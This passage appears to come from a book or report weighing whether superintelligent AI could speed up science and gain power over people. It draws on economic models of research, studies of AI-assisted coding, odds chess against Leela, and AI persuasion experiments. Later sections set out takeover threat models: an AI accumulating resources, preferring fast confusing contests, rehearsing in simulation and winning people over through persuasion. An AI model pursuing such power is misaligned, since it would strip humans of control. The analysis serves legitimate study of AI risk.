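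Working on hundreds of projects at once would also require a laboratory and equipment for each one. Amodei does not estimate how quickly laboratory capacity could grow. He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new instruments need several attempts, and each attempt takes time.

### How research tasks combine

The economist Benjamin Jones built a model of the marginal returns to intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. "Machine" covers microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The speed of progress is a kind of average of the output at every task:

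speed of progress = (average of *r*^θ)^(1/θ)

Here *r* is the output at a task. The number θ (theta) sets how much the worst tasks hold back the rest. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI then raises the output of one of them to 100. The speed of progress depends heavily on θ:

| θ | Kind of average | New speed of progress | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
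| 1 | Arithmetic | 50.5 | None |
| 0 | Geometric | 10 | None |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.98 | 2 |

With θ at −1, the model behaves like the shopping trip, where the slow hour sets the limit. When θ is below zero, no amount of skill at one task can make up for slowness at another.

Jones then asks what would happen if the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do. About a third of research and development spending is not on labour, so he assumes that machines account for a third of the cost. With θ at −1, progress would become only 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the work would speed it up by a factor of 1.5, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks would speed it up by another factor of 1.5. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, leaving the rest to telescopes and centrifuges, progress would become only 1.44 times as fast.

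Progress speeds up much more if AI also takes over tasks that people do now. Jones's formula gives these ceilings for infinitely capable machines:

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | θ = −½ | θ = −1 | θ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 27 | 9 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 3,375 | 225 | 37 |

With θ at −1, even infinitely intelligent AI could not speed up progress tenfold unless it took over slightly more than half of people's research tasks. Jones therefore expects huge gains in mathematics or software design, where the work is almost entirely thinking, and more modest gains in drug development or particle physics.

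These ceilings depend on θ, which is hard to measure. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. But that work compared teams of people, not machines far more capable than people. Jones also observes that his computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy nearly that much faster.

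The list of tasks in the model is also fixed. A scientist who finds a way to avoid an experiment removes a task from the list rather than speeding it up. If a superintelligence could do this often, progress could go well above the model's ceilings.

Even the low ceilings allow important changes. Jones considers productivity growth rising from 1.8 percent a year to 2.6 percent, about 1.44 times as fast. Over 150 years, living standards would multiply by about 15 at the slower rate and about 47 at the faster one. But he warns that an early burst of growth may fade, because discoveries in many fields get harder after the easier ones have been made. Slow fields would also hold back the whole economy, much as slow tasks hold back a field.

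### When intelligence runs out of things to control

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) models the whole economy instead of research, to find the assumption behind the different forecasts of AI experts and economists. It divides production into a physical part, such as ovens and cooks, and an intelligence part, such as recipes. A better recipe reduces waste and improves the taste of the food, but no recipe lets one oven produce a thousand dinners.

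A simplified version of their formula is:

output = (½*P*^ρ + ½*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*P* is the physical input and *I* is intelligence. The number ρ (rho) does the same job as θ in Jones's model. If it is below zero, the two inputs are complements, and if it is above zero they are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. With the physical input fixed at 1, the two assumptions give very different results:

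| Intelligence | Output if complements (ρ = −1) | Output if substitutes (ρ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

In the middle column, intelligence "saturates", meaning that further increases add almost nothing. This limits output itself for as long as the physical input stays the same, so it is a stricter ceiling than Jones's, which limits the speed of progress but would let technology keep improving.

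Kording and Marinescu chose to treat intelligence and physical inputs as complements in their main case. They borrowed an estimate of how well machines substitute for workers in manufacturing, and did not measure how well intelligence substitutes for physical inputs.

Research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year, even as the number of researchers and the power of their computers have grown. Computers and communications technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although the cost of computing power was halving every couple of years. These figures show that more thinking and calculating don't bring proportionate gains, but they don't establish why. Research productivity could be falling because the remaining discoveries are harder to make, not because there are too few laboratories.

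Their evidence about individuals is less persuasive. They cite the plateau in cognitive ability among top Swedish earners, which did not appear in Finland or Norway, and a famous American study of gifted children that rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQ scores were too low. Those rejections are evidence about tests, but have little bearing on whether physical inputs limit what intelligence can do.

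The assumption that matters most in the long run is that physical inputs grow slowly. An AI that designed better robots, which then built more robots, would increase *P* as well as *I*. Kording and Marinescu reply that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, and that the fall is slowing. Over that period the price halved about every 13 years, whereas they estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. This is a good reason to expect robots to lag behind software. But people designed all those robots, so the trend is a poor guide to how quickly a superintelligence could improve them.

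### Doing more with fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares think the shopping trip overstates how big an obstacle waiting would be, because thinking can shorten the waiting too. Suppose the shopper writes her list in the order of the shelves and halves her time in the shop. The trip by car then takes 0.7 hours, which is 4.3 times as fast as the original trip. This exceeds the formula's ceiling of three, which assumed that her time in the shop stayed the same.

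A better thinker may be able to shorten the slow part of research in several ways. She may realise that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests side by side instead of one careful test. She may also combine several tests in one experiment and separate the results afterwards.

Combining tests can save a lot of time. Suppose that one of 1,000 water samples is contaminated and each test takes a day. Testing the samples one at a time could take almost three years. A chemist could instead number them from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and mix ten pools of water. The first pool gets a little from every sample whose first digit is 1, the second from every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. She tests all ten pools on the same day, then reads each contaminated pool as a 1 and each clean pool as a 0 to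 get the number of the contaminated sample. This design cuts the time from almost three years to one day, but cutting it further would require a faster test.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence, because it thinks very fast, would notice that it spends most of its time waiting and would work on that problem first. They suggest that it might order one bacterium that can make many different drugs and responds to radio signals, so that it no longer has to wait for laboratory staff. This example is speculative, and designing such a bacterium would probably require slow experiments of its own.

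Sometimes an agent could skip the test and prepare for every likely result. Governments and drug companies did something similar in 2020, when they paid to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines before trials had shown which ones worked. They saved months by risking billions of dollars on doses they might have had to throw away. This method takes more money and equipment, so an agent with neither can't use it.

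People already think more before testing when tests cost more. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, programmers test constantly and fix whatever breaks, because testing software is cheap. Engineers who build space probes spend far longer on the design, because they can't easily repair a probe after launch. If thinking became thousands of times cheaper while experiments cost the same, researchers would probably replace some of their experiments with thought. On this view, thinking and experiments are partly what economists call substitutes. The main disagreement is over how far thinking can replace experiments, which probably differs between fields.

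### General relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as an example of how little data a good thinker needs. They write that scientists took eight years to test the theory on new data, by photographing stars near the sun during the eclipse of May 1919 and measuring how much their light bent. They argue that the wait didn't delay science, because careful thinkers could already see that the theory was right from its explanation of a known oddity in Mercury's orbit.

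Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, so the wait was three and a half years, not eight. The eight years count from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of the bending of starlight that was half the correct amount. He doubled the figure in 1915 by improving the theory, without any new measurement of starlight. That is impressive support for the idea that thinking can replace an experiment, but anyone who had trusted his reasoning in 1911 and skipped the test would have believed a wrong number for four years.

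Old data were also essential to Einstein's success. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used an unfinished version of general relativity to calculate the extra shift, and got less than half the observed amount. Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. The finished theory gave the right answer. He needed no new experiment because astronomers had already spent decades measuring Mercury's position.

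The Mercury result was convincing because Einstein had no number he could adjust to fit it. Theories in other fields often have many such numbers, and they can match old data closely and still be wrong. Vonich and Hakim, for example, could make a weather model match the past almost equally well by changing either the starting state or the model itself. In such fields, scientists need new data to tell a true explanation from one that merely fits the old data.

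Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with satellites could have tested general relativity in less than a day by comparing clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. This is true, but in 1915 nobody had rockets that could reach orbit or clocks accurate enough for the test. Both arrived in the 1950s. A faster civilisation might have built them sooner, but only after a long series of experiments with engines, fuels and electronics.

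Physics may also be the most favourable case for reasoning. A few equations determine the orbit of Mercury, but whether a new drug will damage the liver depends on thousands of details of human biology that evolution happened to produce. People have to measure these details before they can reason about them.

### The Human Genome Project

The other main example is the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all the DNA in a human being. Yudkowsky and Soares say the researchers planned to spend fifteen years and $3 billion, but finished two years early and $300 million under budget because they kept improving their methods. They add that the researchers did most of the work in the last two years.

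The totals are right, but the timing is wrong. The researchers produced most of a rough draft in 1999 and 2000, then spent until 2003 mainly filling gaps and correcting errors. This helps the argument, because better machines and methods did most of the reading in even less time. However, the project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, which is only 1.15 times faster. The planners had already expected methods to improve, so this comparison leaves out much of what the improvements achieved.

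The "finished" genome also lacked about 8 percent of the DNA, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together. Researchers could not have worked out the missing sequence from the 2003 data, however well they reasoned. They filled in nearly all of it in 2022, with instruments that could read much longer pieces.

Progress since the project is better evidence that people can remove a bottleneck. Amodei notes that the cost of reading DNA has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Both sides can use this history. Ingenuity made a very slow step fast, but it took many years, a great deal of equipment and thousands of people, and finding out what the genes do then became the slowest step.

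### From code to finished software

Studies of workers who use AI can show how much of a gain at one task carries over to the final product. The early gains were small. Kording and Marinescu cite a Danish study in which people who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time. In American surveys from 2024, users reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, or 1.4 percent averaged across all workers. But these figures are for chatbots, and many programmers now use AI agents that write software with little supervision.

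Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They tracked three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete a whole task alone. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the current year might have been using AI privately.

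Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. These are the effects of all three tools together:

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
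| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The shopping formula gives a rough idea of what could cause this. If writing code made up 36 percent of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, developers would produce 1.3 times as many releases. Even if coding took no time, they would produce only about 1.6 times as many.

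Demirer and colleagues say the pattern arises because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Values below 1 mean that the two are complements. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a θ of −3, which has the lowest ceilings in the table of Jones's results. The comparison is loose because Jones modelled research, while Demirer's team estimated the elasticity from the stages of software production.

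The researchers also counted new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number has grown overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Apps also need customers' attention, an input that faster programming doesn't increase.

These results don't show that the extra lines of code were wasted. A developer who publishes one version a month may put more improvements into each, which a count of releases doesn't measure. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and had little information about software that companies write for their own use. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, although the two groups' output had followed similar trends beforehand. A 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues,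 which Demirer and colleagues cite, found that AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. So the size of the effect depends on the tools, the people and the method of study.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that told its developers to double their output. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had reached 1.8 times their earlier level. The researchers checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. They found that the number of files in each pull request had not fallen, and lines of code had grown faster than pull requests. Each developer's output rose after they began using AI, not when the company announced the target, and took about nine months to double.

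Developers also worked more. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of work outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. The extra days explain only a small part of the gain, since output per active day rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Bug fixes grew more than new features, to 2.6 times their earlier number compared with 2.1 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the developers were repairing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

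This is strong evidence of more activity, but a pull request is not a finished product. In Demirer and colleagues' data, 2.5 times as many pull requests came with only 1.3 times as many releases. A doubling in pull requests at one company may therefore mean much less than twice as much useful software.

### AI research that speeds up AI research

The same tools help researchers build better AI, which could then help them build the next system faster. If this feedback, called recursive self-improvement, were strong enough, AI progress would keep speeding up without any increase in human effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the conditions for this.

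They express each link in the feedback as an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in AI makes research 0.5 percent more productive, and that a 1 percent gain in research productivity improves AI by 0.8 percent. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. An initial improvement of 10 percent leads to another 4 percent, then 1.6 percent, and so on, and the total levels off at about 17 percent. With a strength of 1.2, each round would be larger than the last, and progress would accelerate by itself.

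Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. This fits the evidence from software. Writing code is only part of AI research, which also needs computer chips, time to train models, and good judgement about which experiments to run. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests seemed to lack that judgement.

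The pace of AI progress makes it hard to judge the strength of the feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In its model, rapid progress can come entirely from other sources, such as greater spending, while the feedback remains weak. The feedback can also become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, then fade as research gets harder.

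Companies could pass the threshold for acceleration together even if none of them would pass it alone. Suppose that each 1 percent improvement at any of three companies leads to a further 0.4 percent improvement there, and that the other two learn enough from it to gain 0.4 percent each. Each company's own feedback loop has a strength of 0.4, but the industry's has a strength of 1.2. Someone measuring only one company could therefore conclude that acceleration was far off when the industry had already passed the threshold.

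Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks it will affect the rest of science less than people might imagine, because faster thinkers would still need the same cells, accelerators and clinical trials. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that those thinkers would also be better at finding ways around these constraints. For AI research itself, measurements could help answer the question. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could collect and feasibly publish, which would let outsiders improve on the rough calculation.

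## Whether intelligence brings power over others

An AI could find ways round slow experiments, give excellent advice for years and still have no control over anyone. People who expect AI to take control often compare it with humans' position among other animals. In Bostrom's example, gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. The argument is that humans control other species because humans are more intelligent, so a machine that surpassed humans by a similar margin would control humans.

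The argument assumes that individual intelligence explains human power. It also assumes that intelligence would give a machine power in the same way. Unlike early humans, though, the machine would have to compete with the species that built it, and people would start with nearly all the money and weapons and could switch the machine off.

### Where human power came from

Grace questions the first assumption by comparing two people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, can easily get furniture, electronics and drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes largely from intelligence, but mostly from that of other people, who shared and saved up small discoveries over thousands of years. Bob also has banks, the internet and millions of people to trade with, while Alice might occasionally meet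 another tribe.

If society supplies most of what a person has, someone twice as clever gets a somewhat larger share of the same technology, not technology that is twice as good. Grace gives the example of the Manhattan Project, in which about 100,000 people worked for several years to build the atomic bomb. The brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined them, but the work still took years. Even a newcomer who did the work of 1,000 people would have added only 1 percent to the workforce and shortened a three-year project by about 11 days.

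Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the few best people. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Then society as a whole can't solve one either, and an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician would surpass all of humanity at that task.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people often depend on inherited methods that nobody fully understands. One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, people grate and wash the root, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids to stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but leaves some of the poison, and the harm can take years to appear. A clever cook who reasoned that the other steps were unnecessary would see no sign of a mistake, and would be less safe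 than someone who followed the custom.

In discussing Henrich's example, *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that copying can fail when conditions change. If the usual materials run out, someone who knows why each step matters can adapt the method, but someone who only copies it may not know which steps she can safely change.

### A wheel that improved without understanding

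In 2019, Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested whether a design can improve when nobody understands it. They asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the student could slide inwards or outwards. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next person in the chain.

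The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the centre and on whether the wheel starts with more weight at the top and to one side. After their tries, the students took a test of understanding, in which they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour at the end of the first student's turn to 146 at the end of the fifth's, with a possible maximum of about 154. But the fifth students did no better on the test than the first, getting about 4.5 out of ten right.

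In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete, and students who inherited a theory about one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other one worse.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. They got the same general result but interpreted it differently. They argue that the experiment measures what people do rather than how they think, so it can't show that the improvement happened without causal reasoning. A research group in Lyon had also run a version and concluded that individual skill at reasoning about physical objects matters.

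This criticism seems right. With 12 positions on each of four spokes, there are 20,736 possible designs, and each chain tried only 25. Derex and his colleagues acknowledge that the students did not search at random, and that good intuitions probably sped up the improvement. The task is also far simpler than designing a bow or a canoe. The experiment shows that a group can improve a design without being able to explain it. That is enough to refute the idea that every advanced tool must have had a brilliant inventor, but not to show that inventors' intelligence is unimportant.

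### Children and apes

If culture is the main source of human power, people might differ from other apes mostly in how well they learn from one another. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises a 2007 study in which Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave a wide range of tests to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on tasks about the social world.

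Herrmann's result fits the cultural explanation, because the children were already ahead of chimpanzees in social skills before they started school. But toddlers are a limited guide to adults, whose physical reasoning is far better than a chimpanzee's. Some of that later advantage comes from language and teaching, and some may come from human brains taking much longer to mature.

The tests may also miss differences in intelligence between species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, and the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. Either the gap in intelligence between apes and monkeys is smaller than most people assume, or the tests are too coarse to detect it. If they are too coarse, they could also have missed a difference between children and chimpanzees.

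Even if culture explains most of human power, brains still matter. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from one another, but they have not built up anything like human technology, and some difference in their minds must help explain this. A more accurate version of the first assumption is that human brains let people accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge made them powerful. This took roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time people had little more control over their surroundings than other large animals did.

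### How AI systems could use what people have accumulated

An AI would not have to repeat those 300,000 years, because it can learn from the books, scientific papers and computer code that people have written. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting knowledge from this record and at coordinating with one another. If so, the cultural explanation of human power might be a reason to worry more about AI, because AI could be better than people at the things that made people powerful.

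*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory research on how groups accumulate improvements. Groups do this more readily when they are larger and their members can accurately pass on what they know, for example by teaching. Software has a great advantage in both respects. If training one surgeon takes 15 years, training 1,000 takes 15,000 years of study. Once a company has trained one AI, it can make 1,000 exact copies in the time it takes to copy the files.

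Exact copies share the same blind spots, so adding more of them doesn't correct the resulting errors. The research on groups also found that people who were only partly connected could accumulate more knowledge, perhaps because different parts of the group try different things. A company could get some of this variety by giving its copies different experiences or by using several models.

Some knowledge is also missing from the written record. Grace mentions habits that people pick up from one another, and factories whose owners benefit from the engineers' design work without understanding it. An AI could access such knowledge by working in factories and offices, but only if people let it work there.

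Grace's example of the Manhattan Project also suggests we should compare the total thinking done by AI systems with that done by people. AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann could not take over the world, but Grace thinks they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. Only part of the AI systems' thinking matters here, because much of it would go to tasks people gave them rather than to plans of their own. How fast that part would grow is an empirical question that the comparison with gorillas doesn't address.

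### Money, allies and legal standing

Grace also disputes the second assumption, that greater intelligence would overcome every other advantage. She points out that species of every level of intelligence coexist. Elephants, for example, do not rule gnats, and do not obviously have more control over their surroundings than gnats do.

Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't control them, which refutes the general rule that the cleverer species always ends up in charge. But the example is weak evidence about a machine whose goals involve getting something people have, because elephants and gnats seldom compete for anything and elephants gain nothing by controlling gnats.

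Her evidence about people is more relevant. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 percent of the population, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Mensa, a society for people with very high IQ scores, does not have major influence in the world. Many people who become rich and famous through their intelligence are writers or comedians, who display it to an audience instead of using it to plan. Like the test scores of Swedish leaders, this evidence covers only the human range of intelligence.

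As Grace notes, large companies can do things far beyond the ability of any individual, and they seek money and influence. They cause problems, but people have mostly kept them under control. One reason may be that the people in them can refuse orders or report crimes, a safeguard that a company run entirely by AI would lack.

Besides intelligence, Grace lists money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination as things that help an agent gain power. An AI may start without any of them. It can't vote, and without legal rights it would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. Employers who can't tell what an AI values also have a reason to prefer people. Even an AI with good intentions would face this distrust if it couldn't prove them.

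She then distinguishes two claims about how power changes over time. One is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain a larger share. The other is that whoever is more intelligent will tend to gain a larger share, even if a rival starts with much more of everything else. If the first claim is true, people's lead over AI should grow, so someone who expects AI to take over has to rely on the second.

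The second claim depends on how much faster an AI's resources grow than people's. Suppose people start with 100 times an AI's resources, and theirs grow by 10 percent a year. If the AI's resources grow by 20 percent a year, they will overtake people's in about 53 years. If they double every year, they will do so in about eight. But this holds only if the AI keeps what it earns. Grace expects AI systems to sell their work, as people do, but expects the money to go to the AIs' owners. If so, an AI that owned nothing would have no resources to grow, however profitable it was.

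### Authority and friction

Patel argues that power comes mainly from trust and authority. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, so officials and soldiers follow its orders. The president's own reasoning ability contributes only a little to that power. On Patel's view, a brilliant AI without any authority would have about as much power as a brilliant physicist.

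In *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, Adam Elkus argues that stories of AI takeover leave out the difficulty of getting other people to cooperate. He borrows the term "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for everything that goes wrong when people carry out a plan. Elkus's main example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Vladimir Putin planned it with a few close advisers and depended on spies and officers for information. At each level, people told their superiors what they wanted to hear, and Putin badly underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight.

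People also learn to exploit systems that try to manage them. Elkus describes Uber and Lyft drivers who coordinated to push up the prices set by the companies' software. He thinks people would also manipulate an AI that tried to manipulate them.

Elkus admits that these points do not decisively rule out a takeover. Friction would also hamper the people trying to stop one. Governments would have to agree that the AI was dangerous and then get the public to cooperate, which could go badly. In Elkus's own example, American health authorities failed to get people to wear masks during the pandemic. The example of Putin also supports both sides, since friction kept him from winning a quick victory but he stayed in power.

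Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete other firms by offering better or cheaper products, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone. Customers would willingly pay these firms, which would use existing laws to own property and enforce contracts. Human shareholders might formally remain in charge while relying on AI for every important decision. An AI could gain influence this way without overcoming human authority or being clever enough to defeat people who started with more resources, because people would hand those resources over.

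### Errors that an observer can't predict

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who doubt the power of intelligence often imagine an opponent who makes obvious mistakes. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page from the online supplement to their book, uses Magnus Carlsen as an example of an opponent who doesn't. An ordinary player who sees Carlsen make a move that looks bad checks the board for what she has missed instead of celebrating.

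They call this relationship relative efficiency. Carlsen is efficient relative to an ordinary player because she can't predict his mistakes, although he makes some that a stronger chess program could find. The idea applies to predictions as well as actions. Suppose that very advanced aliens estimated the number of hydrogen atoms in the sun. Their estimate would be slightly wrong, but we couldn't tell whether it was too high or too low. If we thought of a reason why it might be too low, the aliens would probably have thought of it too.

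The stock market is an everyday example. Someone who buys Nintendo shares because he likes its games and expects the company to do well is buying from people who know about the games too. If traders had overlooked a popular game, the first to notice would have bought shares and pushed up the price. Prices are often wrong, but most investors can't tell whether they are too high or too low.

This is a good reason not to rely on outwitting a superintelligence, but it doesn't mean the superintelligence would win. An agent can be efficient relative to another and still be in a hopeless position. In chess, a player with only a king left will lose to a beginner who has a king and queen and knows how to use them, even if the losing player makes the best possible move every time. Similarly, most investors can't beat the market, but they can avoid losing their savings to it by refusing to trade.

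The gap in ability also has to be large. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a moderately better chess player will sometimes make blunders that her opponent recognises. Today's AI systems still make errors that ordinary people can see, such as paying a supplier that has gone out of business.

### Playing chess without a rook

Yudkowsky and Soares add that Carlsen could start a game one rook down against an ordinary player and probably still win. A larger gap in skill would make up for a larger handicap. Chess players call such a handicap "odds", and matches at odds measure how much material an advantage in skill can offset.

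According to *Search-contempt* (2025), before 2023 even the best chess programs could not consistently beat players rated above about 2000, a rating typical of a strong club player, when the program started without one of its pieces. This changed when the developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, trained versions of it specifically to play with such a handicap.

The early results were mixed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat a version without this special training by six wins to two when the program started without a knight. In December, a specially trained version beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, by six wins to one. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the program also beat Aleksandr Lenderman with the same handicap. Kaufman's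 *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost both when the program started without a knight and when it started without a rook.

The results of these and two later events appear below. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time for each player | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
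| Knight | Navara (untrained version) | Fast | 30% |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Knight | Liang | Fast | 68% |
| Knight | Nakamura | Fast | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% |
| Rook | 17 strong players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% |
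| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% |

The last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which describes an online contest with a $300 prize for the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the speed shown. Only Xiong won the prize, and he had a losing record on his first day.

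The Jerusalem players did badly even with an extra rook and plenty of time, but they were much weaker than the grandmasters in the row above, with an average rating of 2166 compared with 2714. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that the program performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. Giving its opponents time to think therefore lowered its performance rating by almost 600 points, though it still played quickly itself.

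Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the program on his home computers, estimates that a player rated about 2400 who starts with an extra rook would break even against it in slow games. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2700 would score about 85 percent with the same advantage. So the best human players would still beat a far superior player if they started with an extra rook and had enough time to think. Kaufman is not neutral, but the estimate is unfavourable to his own program.

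At queen odds, the program played best when it examined only about 800 positions a move, so more computing power was not the main reason for the improvement. When it examined many more, it began to play like an ordinary chess program and did worse. This is probably because every move loses against a perfect opponent when a player starts without a queen, so a program that assesses moves against perfect replies has little basis for choosing between them. A program that predicts human replies can choose positions in which people tend to go wrong and keep the game complicated until its opponent runs short of time.

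### What chess leaves out

These matches support the claim that greater ability can make up for fewer resources, and show that how much it can make up for depends on the situation. An agent that wants to overcome a large disadvantage should look for fast, confusing contests, while its opponents should slow the contest down and keep it simple. In Jerusalem, the people who beat the program mostly found ways to simplify their positions.

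The rules of these matches also exclude help from other computers. A grandmaster with an extra rook and a chess program to advise her would almost certainly beat Leela. In a conflict with a dangerous AI, people could use other AI systems if they had ones they trusted.

Leela can also lose and try again. By December 2025 the odds versions had played more than a million games, and its developers adjusted its opening moves based on how well they worked against people. An AI that tried to seize power could practise in simulations, but if its first real attempt failed, people might not allow a second.

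In other respects, chess makes things harder for the more intelligent side than the real world does. A player who starts without a rook can't earn another by trading, invent a new piece or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides, but an agent in the real world can do some form of all three. Persuasion may be the most important, because an AI that could win people over would not need to defeat them.

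### A contest in persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI systems would be natural leaders, partly because they think leadership depends less on processing information quickly than on other qualities. However, recent experiments suggest that fast information processing can be very persuasive, even though the ability to persuade people seems a clear example of those other qualities.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an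 AI about a non-political topic.

The AI systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to champion debaters:

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
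| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers estimated that no individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

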